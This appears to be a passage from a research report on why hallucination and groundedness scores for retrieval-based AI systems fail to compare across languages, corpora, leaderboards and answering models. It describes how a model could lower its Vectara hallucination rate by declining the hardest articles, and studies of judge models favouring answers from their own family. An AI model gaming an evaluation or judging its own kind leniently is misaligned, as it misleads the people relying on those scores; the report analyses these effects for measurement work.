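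The most relevant finding comes from *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to evaluate the faithfulness of summaries in several languages. How well a model evaluated summaries consistently followed its general ability in the language. A judge that reads English better than Nepali would then make more mistakes on Nepali answers, so equally grounded answers would get different scores. This would plausibly violate invariance, but a general accuracy figure can't show whether the Nepali hallucination rate would be too high or too low, because that depends on whether the extra mistakes are missed hallucinations or false alarms.

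Changing the prompt may not solve the problem for every judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends checking both the judge and the prompting strategy in each language before using them. Alfano and colleagues had more success with training on artificially generated summaries in several languages, which avoids the cost of human labels. Their approach outperformed both leading English evaluators and one based on machine translation.

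### Fitting a metric to a domain

Training on the right material also helps with specialist subjects. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.977 on HaluEval. For SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the most effective adaptation was to fine-tune PubMedBERT, a language model pretrained on biomedical papers. It reached 0.808, which is useful on a harder subject but well below the HaluEval figure. Broader detectors may be possible. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports that its own method stayed strong on three datasets, while LettuceDetect got worse on datasets unlike its training data.

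Jing and colleagues improved the first version of HHEM by fine-tuning it on property descriptions to which GPT-4o had added unsupported facts. They then tested it on summaries of customer-service conversations, using a scale from 1 (unfaithful) to 5 (faithful). When every sentence contained an added fact, the original HHEM gave an average score of 3.27 and the tuned version gave 1.08. Scores for faithful summaries hardly changed, going from 4.25 to 4.16.

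So training on one kind of travel text helped with another. However, GPT-4o wrote the added facts in both sets, and some were absurd, such as a comparison between the cost of a booking and the price of a new iPhone. HHEM may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's additions. Jing and colleagues also found that they could easily overtrain the model, making it too strict about any creative wording.

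Combining metrics is another option. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, collected 100 human judgements in each of several domains and trained a model to weight word overlap, language-model judges and other measures. The table shows how closely the combined metric and the best single metric each correlate with human ratings.

| Domain | Best single metric | Combined metric |
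|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Long answers | 0.659 | 0.795 |
| Questions about conversations | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Dialogue summaries | 0.578 | 0.581 |

The combination did better everywhere, but only the gain for long answers was large. The other gains could be due to chance, because there were so few human judgements. The weights also differed by domain. Measures that compare diagrams of the facts in two texts contributed 43% of the score for dialogue summaries and 24% for questions about conversations.

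Such tailoring can make a metric more accurate in every domain without making its scores comparable across domains. A combined score of 0.7 for long answers and one of 0.7 for dialogue summaries come from different formulas, and the method doesn't ensure that they represent the same degree of faithfulness. High correlations don't ensure this either, because one domain's scores can be consistently too high without lowering the correlation. To compare two products, a company would also need to have people label answers from both under the same rule, and to check that equally grounded answers get similar scores.

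### Non-invariance or a different mix of cases

The studies fall into two groups, depending on whether a metric with fixed error rates could have produced the same result.

| Result | Could a metric with fixed error rates produce it? | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Low precision in clinical summaries | Largely | Low prevalence |
| HalluScan's transferred thresholds | Largely | Different prevalence |
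| ReDeEP's high overall score on RAGTruth | Yes, by recognising the task | Different prevalence between tasks |
| Bespoke-7B's false alarms within RAGTruth | No | Non-invariance |
| RAGTruth detectors near chance on SQuAD | No | Non-invariance |
| Hallucination neurons in new domains | No | Non-invariance, different labels, or both |

The evidence that scores don't carry over between domains is strongest for detectors that use a model's internal activity and for evaluators that are a few years old. It would be risky to assume that current judges are free of the problem, but none of these studies has tested one across several professions with the same labelling rule.

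The legal test suggests that even a real change in sensitivity may come from a change in the mix of errors, so a company should compare sensitivity separately for each kind of error. Bespoke-7B's false alarms are harder to explain this way, because they occur on claims that contain no errors.

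## What does a different retrieval corpus do to the score?

Two products can cover the same subject but draw on very different documents. A groundedness score depends on those documents by definition. Ragas, for example, breaks the answer into statements and checks which of them the context supports.

The housing assistant's answer about boilers scored 0.75 because the Gas Safe Register didn't appear in its context. If the association added a page about its engineers to the corpus and the search retrieved it next time, the same answer would score 1, although it was true all along. An outdated answer could also get full marks if the search returned an old page with a service interval of two years and the assistant repeated it.

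*Automated Call for Action* (Jurkevicius and Hsu, 2026) describes a prototype meant to help Dutch inspectors screen incidents at a steel producer's two coke plants. For each incident, the system retrieves conditions from the plants' permits, and GPT-5.1 writes a report that cites them. The corpus has only 42 conditions, but some apply to just one plant and the wording overlaps. With a search that combined meaning and keywords, 58.1% of the 74 reports cited a condition belonging to the other plant. Adding a reranker and a filter that pushed such conditions to the bottom of the results cut this to 0%. Ragas faithfulness for the whole report barely changed, from 0.816 to 0.827, because a claim taken from the wrong plant's permit still matches the retrieved text.

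The score for only the legal parts of each report rose from 0.577 to 0.653. This increase of 0.076 is larger than the roughly 0.03 by which scores varied when Jurkevicius and Hsu scored the same reports twice. But a reader could not tell from the 0.577 that over half the reports cited the wrong plant. The 0% wrong-plant rate after filtering is also partly a result of the method, because the filter and the check use the same plant labels.

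A new corpus changes what counts as grounded. It can also change how often the model actually goes beyond its context and how often the metric scores the result incorrectly.

### Gaps in coverage

Users often ask about things that the corpus covers only in part. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a small pilot on this, run in November 2026. In one test question, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether a 70% average is enough. The reference material might cover only the first two. A good answer uses the material for those and makes clear that the third can't be answered.

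Five such questions, each with six versions of the material, made 30 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times, first with no instruction about gaps and then with an instruction to answer only from the material and admit what the material didn't cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the answers.

| | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, instructed | Llama, no instruction | Llama, instructed |
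|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported addition | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

Coverage therefore changes the system's true behaviour, but how much depends heavily on the prompt. Suppose a company moves from a corpus that misses 10% of what users ask to one that misses 40%. At Haiku's rates, the share of parts with an unsupported claim would rise from about 30% to 43% without the instruction, but would stay below 2% with it.

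Gaps also cause errors in the metric. Mohammadi checked 20 answers by hand for unsupported claims and compared the results with two automatic verdicts. The judge built for the pilot agreed on 19. Any Ragas score below 1 counted as a hallucination, and by that rule Ragas flagged all 20 answers, including the five that Mohammadi considered clean, so it agreed on 15. No other threshold would have separated the clean answers from the rest.

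Ragas counted advice, arithmetic on figures in the material, and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported statements. Mohammadi doesn't call this a flaw, because Ragas measures whether an answer stays within its context. But it makes the metric a bad fit for a corpus with gaps, because an assistant that properly admits when it lacks information will lower its score each time. If the company fills the gaps, the score will rise even though the assistant was never at fault.

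The test covered only twenty answers, five of them clean. A metric that wrongly flagged 60% of clean answers would still flag all five about 8% of the time, so the test shows that Ragas's specificity was low here, but not how low. The same person wrote the questions, the labelling rules and the labels.

The choice of judge also affected the pilot's scores. Mohammadi rescored the main set of answers with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

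| Answers without the instruction | Judged by Haiku | Judged by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that Haiku handled correctly | 54% | 30% |
| Parts that Llama handled correctly | 44% | 32% |
| Haiku's lead in percentage points (95% interval) | 10 (1 to 19) | −2 (−11 to 8) |

Haiku's lead over Llama disappears under the second judge, Sonnet. The measured rate of unsupported additions rose from 25% to 56% for Haiku and from 26% to 41% for Llama. Haiku's larger increase could mean that it had scored its own answers too leniently, but the two models also write differently, and Mohammadi couldn't separate the two explanations.

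Many of the hardest cases were answers that slightly overstated the material, such as turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a plain "no". In a blind check of 30 parts from instructed answers, Mohammadi's labels matched Haiku's verdicts on 20 and Sonnet's on 22, a difference too small to show which judge is better.

### Uncertainty when the evidence is thin

Missing evidence can do something worse to an uncertainty signal, which is to reverse it. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, tested perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text:

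PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i, based on the question, the context and the answer so far. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. The hope is that an unsupported claim will be hard to predict from the context and so raise the perplexity.

Perplexity detected unsupported details well when the context contained enough evidence. Ansari and Agrahari used four open models and two question sets to compare faithful answers with answers that contained a deliberate unsupported detail. They matched the answers by length so that a detector couldn't succeed by counting words. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 in all eight combinations of model and question set.

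The next test gave the models only the single best passage and recorded the errors that arose naturally. In two combinations, perplexity's AUROC fell to 0.285 and 0.200, so unsupported answers usually had lower perplexity than supported ones. When the passage lacked the deciding fact, the model could complete the answer from memory, and such answers had low perplexity. With two passages, the AUROC recovered to about 0.75 in both combinations. Low perplexity can therefore indicate a supported answer in a deployment with a thorough corpus but an unsupported one where the corpus is patchy.

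The size of the reversal is uncertain. The 0.200 comes from 100 answers, only seven of which were supported, though its 95% interval (0.07 to 0.40) is still below chance. Some of the "unsupported" answers were refusals that repeated names from the question, so how refusals were labelled may explain part of the result. The high scores may also be inflated, because Ansari and Agrahari created those errors on purpose. On natural, human-labelled answers from RAGTruth, perplexity averaged only 0.584.

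### Documents that conflict

A corpus can contradict itself, for example when someone adds a new policy without removing the old one. Suppose one page of a shop's corpus gives customers 30 days to return goods and a newer page gives them 14. If the search retrieves both, the assistant might choose the wrong one or blend them.

Telling a model to abstain may help less when evidence is misleading or conflicting than when it is missing. Mohammadi cites an experiment by Setiawan (2026) in which this instruction worked well for small models when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. Mohammadi also cites Zhang and Wu (2026), who found that models answered too readily when the evidence conflicted.

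When pages in the corpus conflict, the score also depends on which rule the judge applies, unless the evaluator states which page should take precedence, as Liu and colleagues recommend. A judge that looks for support will pass the outdated answer because the outdated page still says 30 days. If the judge looks for contradictions instead, it could fail even the correct answer, because the outdated page contradicts it.

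### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara replaced all the documents in its hallucination ranking, the best-known public one, in late 2025, which makes the ranking a useful test of what a new corpus does to the score. Vectara asks each model to summarize an article. Its evaluation model, HHEM, scores each summary, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. There is no search step, so the article is the entire context.

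Vectara leaves out articles that a model refuses to summarise when it calculates the model's hallucination rate. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by declining the hardest articles. Vectara also publishes an answer rate so that readers can see how often each model refused. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 100 of 1,000 articles if it summarised them all, a rate of 10%. If it declines 50 of those 100, its hallucination rate falls to 50 out of 950, or 5.3%. Its answer rate would be 95%, which is just enough to qualify for Vectara's chart of the top 25 models.

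The old board handled refusals differently. According to the August 2025 version of Vectara's *hallucination-leaderboard* repository, each model received 1,000 documents, but Vectara computed the rates only from the 831 that every model had summarised, so all the models were scored on the same documents. This filtering could still affect a close comparison. eDiscovery Today's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation* (2024) quotes an early leaderboard note saying that GPT-4 Turbo looked comparable to GPT-4 only because of the filtering. On all the documents, GPT-4 Turbo was about 0.3 percentage points worse.

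### Longer articles

The old articles were short and came mainly from news sites. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) gives a median length of about 217 words, with a quarter of the articles at 42 words or fewer. The new set has over 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara split them into ten groups by length and found that hallucination rates generally rose with length.

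Some of that rise is probably real. A long article gives the model more details to confuse, and a long summary contains more claims that could be wrong. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, the chance that a summary with n claims contains at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a model has an independent 1% chance of hallucinating each claim, the chance that a summary contains at least one hallucination is 4.9% with 5 claims and 18.2% with 20. The hallucination rate for whole summaries can therefore nearly quadruple while the rate per claim stays the same.

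Document length also affects the metric's errors. Some evaluators process long documents in chunks, which more than doubled one evaluator's false alarms in Godbole and Jia's tests. Chunking can also change what the search returns. The embedding models in Jurkevicius and Hsu's system could process only the first 512 tokens of a permit condition, so the end of a long condition did not affect the embedding-based part of the search.

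### Harder articles

About half of the new articles are technically complex, and Vectara found consistently higher hallucination rates for these than for simple ones. Its examples include a personal account of panic attacks (simple) and a chip manual explaining how the voltages on 16 pins determine how the chip starts up (complex).

The prompt and the judge were the same for both kinds of article, so the difference in scores must come from the articles themselves. Models may make more mistakes when they summarise a chip manual, and HHEM may make more mistakes when it checks a summary against one. Both are likely, since a sentence full of register names is difficult for any language model. People would have to label a sample of summaries of each kind to find out how much of the difference comes from mistakes in the summaries.

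### What the rise in rates means

The table compares Vectara's August 2025 figures with those in its announcement of the new board.

| Model | Old board | New board |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% or 4.9%, depending on reasoning effort | Over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3%, or 7.7% for the updated version | Over 10% |

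Vectara says it expected higher rates because the new articles are longer and more challenging. That probably explains a large part of the increase, but Vectara changed several other things at about the same time.

| | Old board | New board |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,000, mostly news | Over 7,700, including law, medicine, finance and technology |
| Prompt | Asks for a concise summary based only on the passage | Also forbids inference, limits the length and gives a set phrase for refusing |
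| Articles behind each rate | The 831 that every model summarised | All those that the model in question summarised |
| Judge | HHEM-2.1 | Commercial HHEM, listed as version 2.3 by May 2026 |

The new prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article's length. That would be about 43 words for the median article on the old leaderboard, where the five models in the comparison averaged between 77 and 139 words. For a 24,000-word article, the limit would be 4,800 words. The cap could therefore have lowered the rates for short articles by forcing models to make fewer claims, while hardly affecting long ones. The ban on inference may also have made models more cautious. The published rates don't show how large these effects were.

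Sources disagree about which version of the judge scored the old board. According to Vectara's repository, it was the commercial version of HHEM-2.1, but Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, say it was the free version, HHEM-2.1-Open. For the new board, the software agency DEV.co lists version 2.3 in *hallucination-leaderboard*, its description of the repository.

An earlier change of judge suggests that the judge's version could affect the score. The first leaderboard used HHEM-1.0, and Vectara launched another when it released HHEM-2.1. Both used about 1,000 short documents, but GPT-4's hallucination rate was about 3% in eDiscovery Today's report from January 2024 and 1.8% in August 2025. The new judge may explain the drop, but changes to the documents or the version of GPT-4 could also have contributed.

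The rate for gpt-oss-120b rose from 2.4% to over 10%. If we suppose, for illustration, that the new rate is exactly 10%, two quite different explanations fit these figures, so the rates alone can't show which is right.

| | Old articles | New articles, if the model got worse | New articles, if HHEM got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 2.0% | 11.6% | 2.0% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
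| Specificity | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.914 |
| Flagged rate | 2.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

In the last column, the model is as reliable as before, and the whole increase comes from false alarms. A shift of that size is plausible, since Bespoke-7B's false-alarm rate differed by 13 percentage points between recent news and web questions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's result is some evidence against this second account. HHEM flagged only 3.3% of its summaries on the new board, so at most 3.3% can have been false alarms. In the last column, false alarms make up 8.4% of all summaries. For false alarms to explain the whole rise, HHEM would have to wrongly flag gpt-oss-120b's summaries much more often than Flash-Lite's.

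On the old board, gpt-oss-120b and Flash-Lite had similar rates, half a percentage point apart, or about four summaries. If HHEM's error rates had changed by the same amount for both models, their new rates would still be close. More likely, gpt-oss-120b copes worse than Flash-Lite with the new articles, the new prompt or both, but HHEM's error rates could still differ between the two models.

Vectara could separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. For instance, it could run the new HHEM on the old summaries to isolate the judge's effect, then give the models the old articles with the new prompt. Without such tests, readers should treat a model's rate from early 2025 and one from 2026 as results from two different measurements.

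### FaithJudge and human labels

Tamber and colleagues also checked how well HHEM agrees with people, and built an alternative called FaithJudge. It works only on articles for which people have already labelled other summaries. A language model sees those summaries, with the hallucinations marked and explained, before it judges a new one. To test FaithJudge on FaithBench, they showed the judge nine labelled summaries of an article and asked it to judge the tenth.

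| Detector | Balanced accuracy on FaithBench |
|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 52.6% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 66.7% |
| Best judge without labelled examples (o3-mini) | 68.8% |
| FaithJudge with o3-mini | 84.0% |

The comparison is biased against HHEM because FaithBench selected its articles using HHEM's disagreements with other detectors. But HHEM-2.1-Open also reached only 64% to 77% on three other datasets when it scored whole summaries. These results are for the free version. Vectara says the leaderboard uses the commercial version, which may be better.

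FaithJudge isn't a perfect standard either. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that people had labelled as clearly hallucinated and 27 of the 203 clean ones, for a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.87. Those figures exclude the benign and questionable cases. When Tamber and colleagues counted these as hallucinations, balanced accuracy fell to 77.6%.

Ten models form 45 pairs, and FaithJudge ordered six of those pairs differently from the human labels. The old leaderboard ordered 16 of them differently, which is closer to the 22 or 23 expected from a random order. However, the leaderboard's ranking came from its own set of mostly ordinary news articles, while the human ranking came from FaithBench's difficult ones. Some of the 16 disagreements may therefore be due to the difference in articles rather than to errors by HHEM.

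FaithJudge can also show how much the documents matter when the judge and method stay the same. Tamber and colleagues used it to score models on FaithBench and three RAGTruth tasks.

| Model | FaithBench summaries | RAGTruth summaries | RAGTruth questions | RAGTruth business data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 7% | 1% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39% | 15% | 9% | 13% |
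| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 13% | 12% | 51% |

The first two columns both cover news-style summaries, but every model's rate is at least two and a half times as high on FaithBench as on the other. The ranking of the models also changes. GPT-4o has a lower rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on RAGTruth's summaries and questions, but a higher rate on its business data.

FaithJudge's balanced accuracy was about 85% on each of the three RAGTruth tasks. The hallucination rates are higher than they would be on typical documents, because Tamber and colleagues kept only the RAGTruth sources for which at least one of the original answers contained a hallucination.

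To use FaithJudge on its own corpus, a company needs human labels for answers about the same documents. With more labelled examples per article, FaithJudge caught noticeably more hallucinations and raised slightly more false alarms. Two deployments that use it could therefore get different hallucination rates just because one team labelled more answers.

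## Are scores comparable when the model being scored changes?

When a company upgrades its assistant, it often keeps the same documents and judge and replaces only the model that writes the answers. The groundedness score can then change because the new model writes differently, even if it goes beyond its context as often as the old one did.

### Claims per answer

The simplest difference between models is answer length, which matters for the same reason as the length of Vectara's summaries. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being unsupported, 9.6% of five-claim answers and 26.1% of fifteen-claim answers will contain at least one unsupported claim. Switching from a model that writes five claims per answer to one that writes fifteen could therefore nearly triple the answer-level hallucination rate while the Ragas score stayed at 0.98. The second model's error rate per claim would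 have to fall to about 0.67%, a third of the original rate, to bring the answer-level rate back to 9.6%.

Both figures are correct. Someone who reads fifteen claims is more likely to encounter an unsupported one. But an answer-level rate depends on both how much a model writes and how closely it keeps to its context. A company needs the claim-level rate and the number of claims to tell which has changed.

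A judge's false alarms build up in the same way, and they do distort the measurement. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of supported claims, and one flagged claim is enough to flag the answer. It would then wrongly flag 4.9% of fully grounded answers with five claims and 14.0% of those with fifteen. Its error rate per claim is the same in both cases, but its specificity for whole answers falls from 0.951 to 0.860 when a model that makes fifteen claims per answer replaces one that makes five.

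OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a real example, though it concerns factuality. In ChatGPT conversations where users had reported a factual error, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims. If the first figure means that the share of claims that were wrong fell by 23%, about a quarter more claims per response would explain the gap, assuming independent errors.

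Models can even rank differently on the two kinds of rate. The table comes from OpenAI's GPT-5 launch chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

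o3 is slightly better than GPT-4o by claim and slightly worse by response, and it wrote more. The differences are small enough that they could be chance.

The chart also suggests that assuming errors are independent overestimates how many responses contain one. GPT-5 Thinking made about 7.5 claims per response. If errors were independent at 4.5% per claim, about 29% of its responses would contain at least one error, but only 4.8% contained a major error. The gap is partly because the 4.8% excludes minor errors. Errors probably also cluster in a few bad responses, which would weaken the effect of response length.

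OpenAI adjusts for length on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations in which longer answers tend to score higher. It estimated the effect by running several models at different verbosity settings, and subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Of the five models OpenAI compares, GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score (64.2) and the lowest adjusted score (50.9). A similar adjustment could work for answer-level hallucination rates, although one estimated on one developer's models might not suit another's.

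### Low faithfulness from strong models

A model's wording can also affect its score. The evaluators that Godbole and Jia tested tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased the source, so a model that paraphrases more could score lower for that reason. This makes a capable model's low score hard to interpret.

*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) gives an example from a competition in answering scientific questions. The organisers supplied ten research papers for each question, some of them irrelevant. Michaels and Johnson built two systems around Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model. One gave Gemma the chunks of the papers that best matched the question. The other also removed weak chunks before Gemma answered and unsupported citations afterwards. For comparison, they gave the raw text of all ten papers to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

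The organisers compared the answers with hidden reference answers. Michaels and Johnson separately computed Ragas faithfulness on 47 questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

| | Gemma | Gemma with filters | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official: word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.132 | 0.126 | 0.188 | 0.169 |
| Official: key facts covered | 0.210 | 0.152 | 0.308 | 0.443 |
| Official: share of cited papers that were relevant | 0.766 | 0.692 | 0.904 | 1.000 |
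| Ragas: support in any of the ten papers | 0.741 | 0.784 | 0.559 | 0.553 |
| Ragas: support in the cited papers | 0.741 | 0.758 | 0.417 | 0.528 |

The two frontier models lead on all three official measures here but trail by about 0.2 on faithfulness. GPT-5.5 loses another 0.14 when the judge can look only at the papers it cited. So some of its claims are supported only by supplied papers it didn't cite, and citing more of them would raise this score.

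Michaels and Johnson conclude that the frontier models identified the right papers and then answered mostly from memory. They also inspected GPT-5.5's output by hand and found that the details typically didn't come from the papers it cited. This is plausible, since such models have learned a lot of science in training.

The metric may also have penalised the way the frontier models write. The prompts asked for a synthesis, not copied text. Gemma saw only selected chunks, so its claims probably stayed close to a few passages, while a model given ten whole papers could combine findings from distant pages. The judge then had to find the support for those combined claims, and such claims caused false alarms in Godbole and Jia's tests. The frontier models also covered the key facts better, which fits this explanation if the reference answers came from the papers, but a model could know the same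 facts from training.

Both explanations could be partly right. The faithfulness scores come from one judge, which Michaels and Johnson acknowledge they hadn't calibrated. The most direct check would be to have people look for each rejected claim in the ten papers without knowing which system wrote it. If they found support for most of GPT-5.5's rejected claims but few of Gemma's, the metric would be at fault. An editor could also reword GPT-5.5's answers to match the papers' language without adding or removing any claims, so any rise in the score would have to come from style.

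A third test is to change a fact in the papers and ask the question again. A model that relies on the papers should repeat the altered fact, and one that relies on memory should give the original. Michaels and Johnson suggest telling the models to stick to extracts, which might well raise their scores. But that instruction would change both where the content comes from and how the answer reads, so higher scores wouldn't show which change was responsible.

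### Judges that score their own model's answers

A judge may also score a new model differently because the two are related. A high score from a related judge could reflect favouritism or better answers. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) separate these possibilities by planting known errors and having every judge assess the same answers.

The experiment started with 300 questions that came with source passages. For each question, a language model picked a fact central to the answer and changed it in every passage that mentioned it. For example, a 48% rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games in the United States became 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered from the altered passages. The same three models judged all the answers against the original passages and were not told that anything had changed. An answer of 35% is therefore faithful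 to the passages the answering model was given but contradicts the ones used to judge it.

The main analysis covers the 275 questions whose alterations passed all the validity checks. The table gives each judge's sensitivity to the planted errors, as a percentage. I added the averages.

| Judge | GPT-5.4's answers | Grok 4.3's answers | Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
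| GPT-5.4 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 83.2 | 81.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 85.0 | 90.6 | 87.3 |
| Average | 80.8 | 82.1 | 86.5 | 83.1 |

For each answer, Selvam and Ghosh compared the judge that matched the author with the other two:

Δ = Y(matching judge) − ½ [Y(second judge) + Y(third judge)]

Y is 1 if the judge flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't, so a judge that is lenient on its own model's answers would make Δ negative. Across answers with the planted error, Δ averaged −0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +1.7. The judges showed no general tendency to miss planted errors in their own model's answers.

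Taken separately, the models had different values of Δ, about −4 for both GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3 and +6.0 for Gemini. Gemini flagged more planted errors in everyone's answers, so its positive value doesn't show that it was harsher on its own. Subtracting the judge's average and the author's average from each cell, then adding back the overall average, removes that effect. This leaves −0.1 for Gemini on its own answers (90.6 − 87.3 − 86.5 + 83.1), −0.5 for GPT-5.4 and −0.4 for Grok, so very little favouritism remains in any of them.

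The result was different for answers that avoided the planted error. Matching judges flagged these 4.3 points less often than other judges did (interval −6.6 to −2.0). One reviewer examined 25 flags on such answers and found no clear false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had flagged a different error. Selvam and Ghosh therefore attribute the gap to a mismatch between their label, which covers only the planted error, and the judge's task, which covers any error.

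That doesn't fully rule out leniency by the matching judges. If the other judges' extra flags were mostly right, the matching judges missed real errors by their own models. The gap disappears when refusals, reports of conflicting evidence and off-topic answers are excluded, so any leniency is confined to those answers. It is also unclear how many of them deserve a flag, because a judge that sees only the original passages may flag a model that accurately reports a conflict in the altered ones.

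Even without favouritism, refusals make scores harder to compare. Grok refused or called the evidence insufficient in 24.7% of its answers, Gemini in 18.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. On average, the judges flagged 38% of these replies as hallucinations. At that rate, refusals would add about 9 percentage points to Grok's hallucination rate and 2 to GPT-5.4's. The mismatch between the two sets of passages probably inflates the 38%. However, Kulkarni and colleagues found with Gemma that other metrics also handle refusals inconsistently.

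In the experiment, the three models gave the original fact instead of the altered one in only 1% to 3% of their answers, so current models don't routinely override their context from memory. This is modest evidence for the style explanation of the LongEval scores, but the models were different from those in LongEval and had been told to use only the passages.

### Favouritism as differential functioning

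Favouritism is easier to find when judges rate general answers. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, had six models answer the same 150 prompts and then rate all the answers, including their own, from 1 to 10. They used the average rating from the other five judges as a stand-in for quality and estimated how many extra points each judge gave itself. The estimate was positive for five of the six judges and averaged 0.38 points. Gemma 4 gave itself 0.82 extra points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave itself almost none.

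These prompts came without source documents, so the judges had more room for taste than they would when checking a figure against a passage. Selvam and Ghosh also cite a 2025 study by Yen-Shan Chen and colleagues that found no significant self-preference in fact-based retrieval tasks. Favouritism is therefore probably a smaller problem for groundedness than for general quality, at least when the error is a plain contradiction. None of these studies inserted claims that the context doesn't mention, which give a judge more discretion.

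Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, build favouritism into a statistical model. When judge r compares answers from models A and B, the probability that it prefers A is

P(A preferred) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_A,r − λ_B,r)

Here θ is a model's ability, γ is the advantage of appearing in a particular position, and λ_A,r is judge r's affinity for model A, meaning the extra credit it gives A for reasons other than quality. The function σ converts the total into a probability, and a total of zero gives 50%. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations judged by GPT-4, Katoch and colleagues estimated an affinity of 0.411 for models from the judge's own family. With that affinity, if two answers were equally good and position had no effect, the judge would prefer the answer from its own family 60% of the time.

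Psychologists look for the same pattern in exams. A question shows differential item functioning if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly because they belong to different groups. In AI evaluation, the scored models are the groups and the judge takes the place of the question. A similar equation could describe grounding flags:

log-odds of a flag = b(ξ) + α_r + λ_i,r

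b(ξ) depends on whether the answer really contains a hallucination, α_r is judge r's general strictness, and λ_i,r is any extra strictness or leniency towards model i. A strict judge raises the log-odds equally for every model, so strictness alone doesn't make one model look worse than another. Differences in λ do, and they violate Meredith's condition, because two equally grounded answers then have different chances of a flag. The subtraction applied to Gemini's scores is a rough way of isolating λ. A single λ per pair also assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards hallucinated and clean answers, which may be too simple.

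The 0.411 should be treated with caution, partly because Katoch and colleagues give no interval for it. With only GPT-4 as judge, high marks for OpenAI's models could reflect either the models' ability or the judge's favouritism, and the data can't separate the two without further assumptions. The full correction also raised the estimates for models from the judge's own provider, although removing favouritism should lower them. Corrections for position and length may explain the increase. A company that wants to estimate λ for its own metric needs judges from several model families and, ideally, human labels on the same answers.

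### Hallucination tests that change between releases

In system cards, the documents in which developers report safety results, the test often changes along with the model.

| OpenAI release | Conversations tested | Rates reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chart | ChatGPT traffic with browsing | Incorrect claims, and responses with a major error |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Conversations with an error that users reported | Incorrect claims, and responses with any error |
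| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Conversations with an error that users reported | Responses with any error, and repeats of the reported error |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Conversations with an error that users reported | Same as for GPT-5.6 |

The series also has a gap, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no hallucination section among its baseline safety evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) drops the claim-level result, which had shown a much larger improvement for GPT-5.5 than the response-level result did. Without it, readers can't tell whether a later model became more accurate or just made fewer claims.

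Even one model's figures can differ greatly between publications. The GPT-5 chart shows GPT-5 Thinking with errors in 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses. In the GPT-5.2 card, according to the news site AIgazine, the same model had errors in 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. A newer version of the model is unlikely to explain why the claim rate fell by three quarters while the response rate rose by half, so OpenAI had probably changed the prompts, the grading or the way it counted errors. Comparing the 4.5% with GPT-5.2's 0.8% would greatly overstate the progress, because the fall within the later card is from 1.1% to 0.8%.

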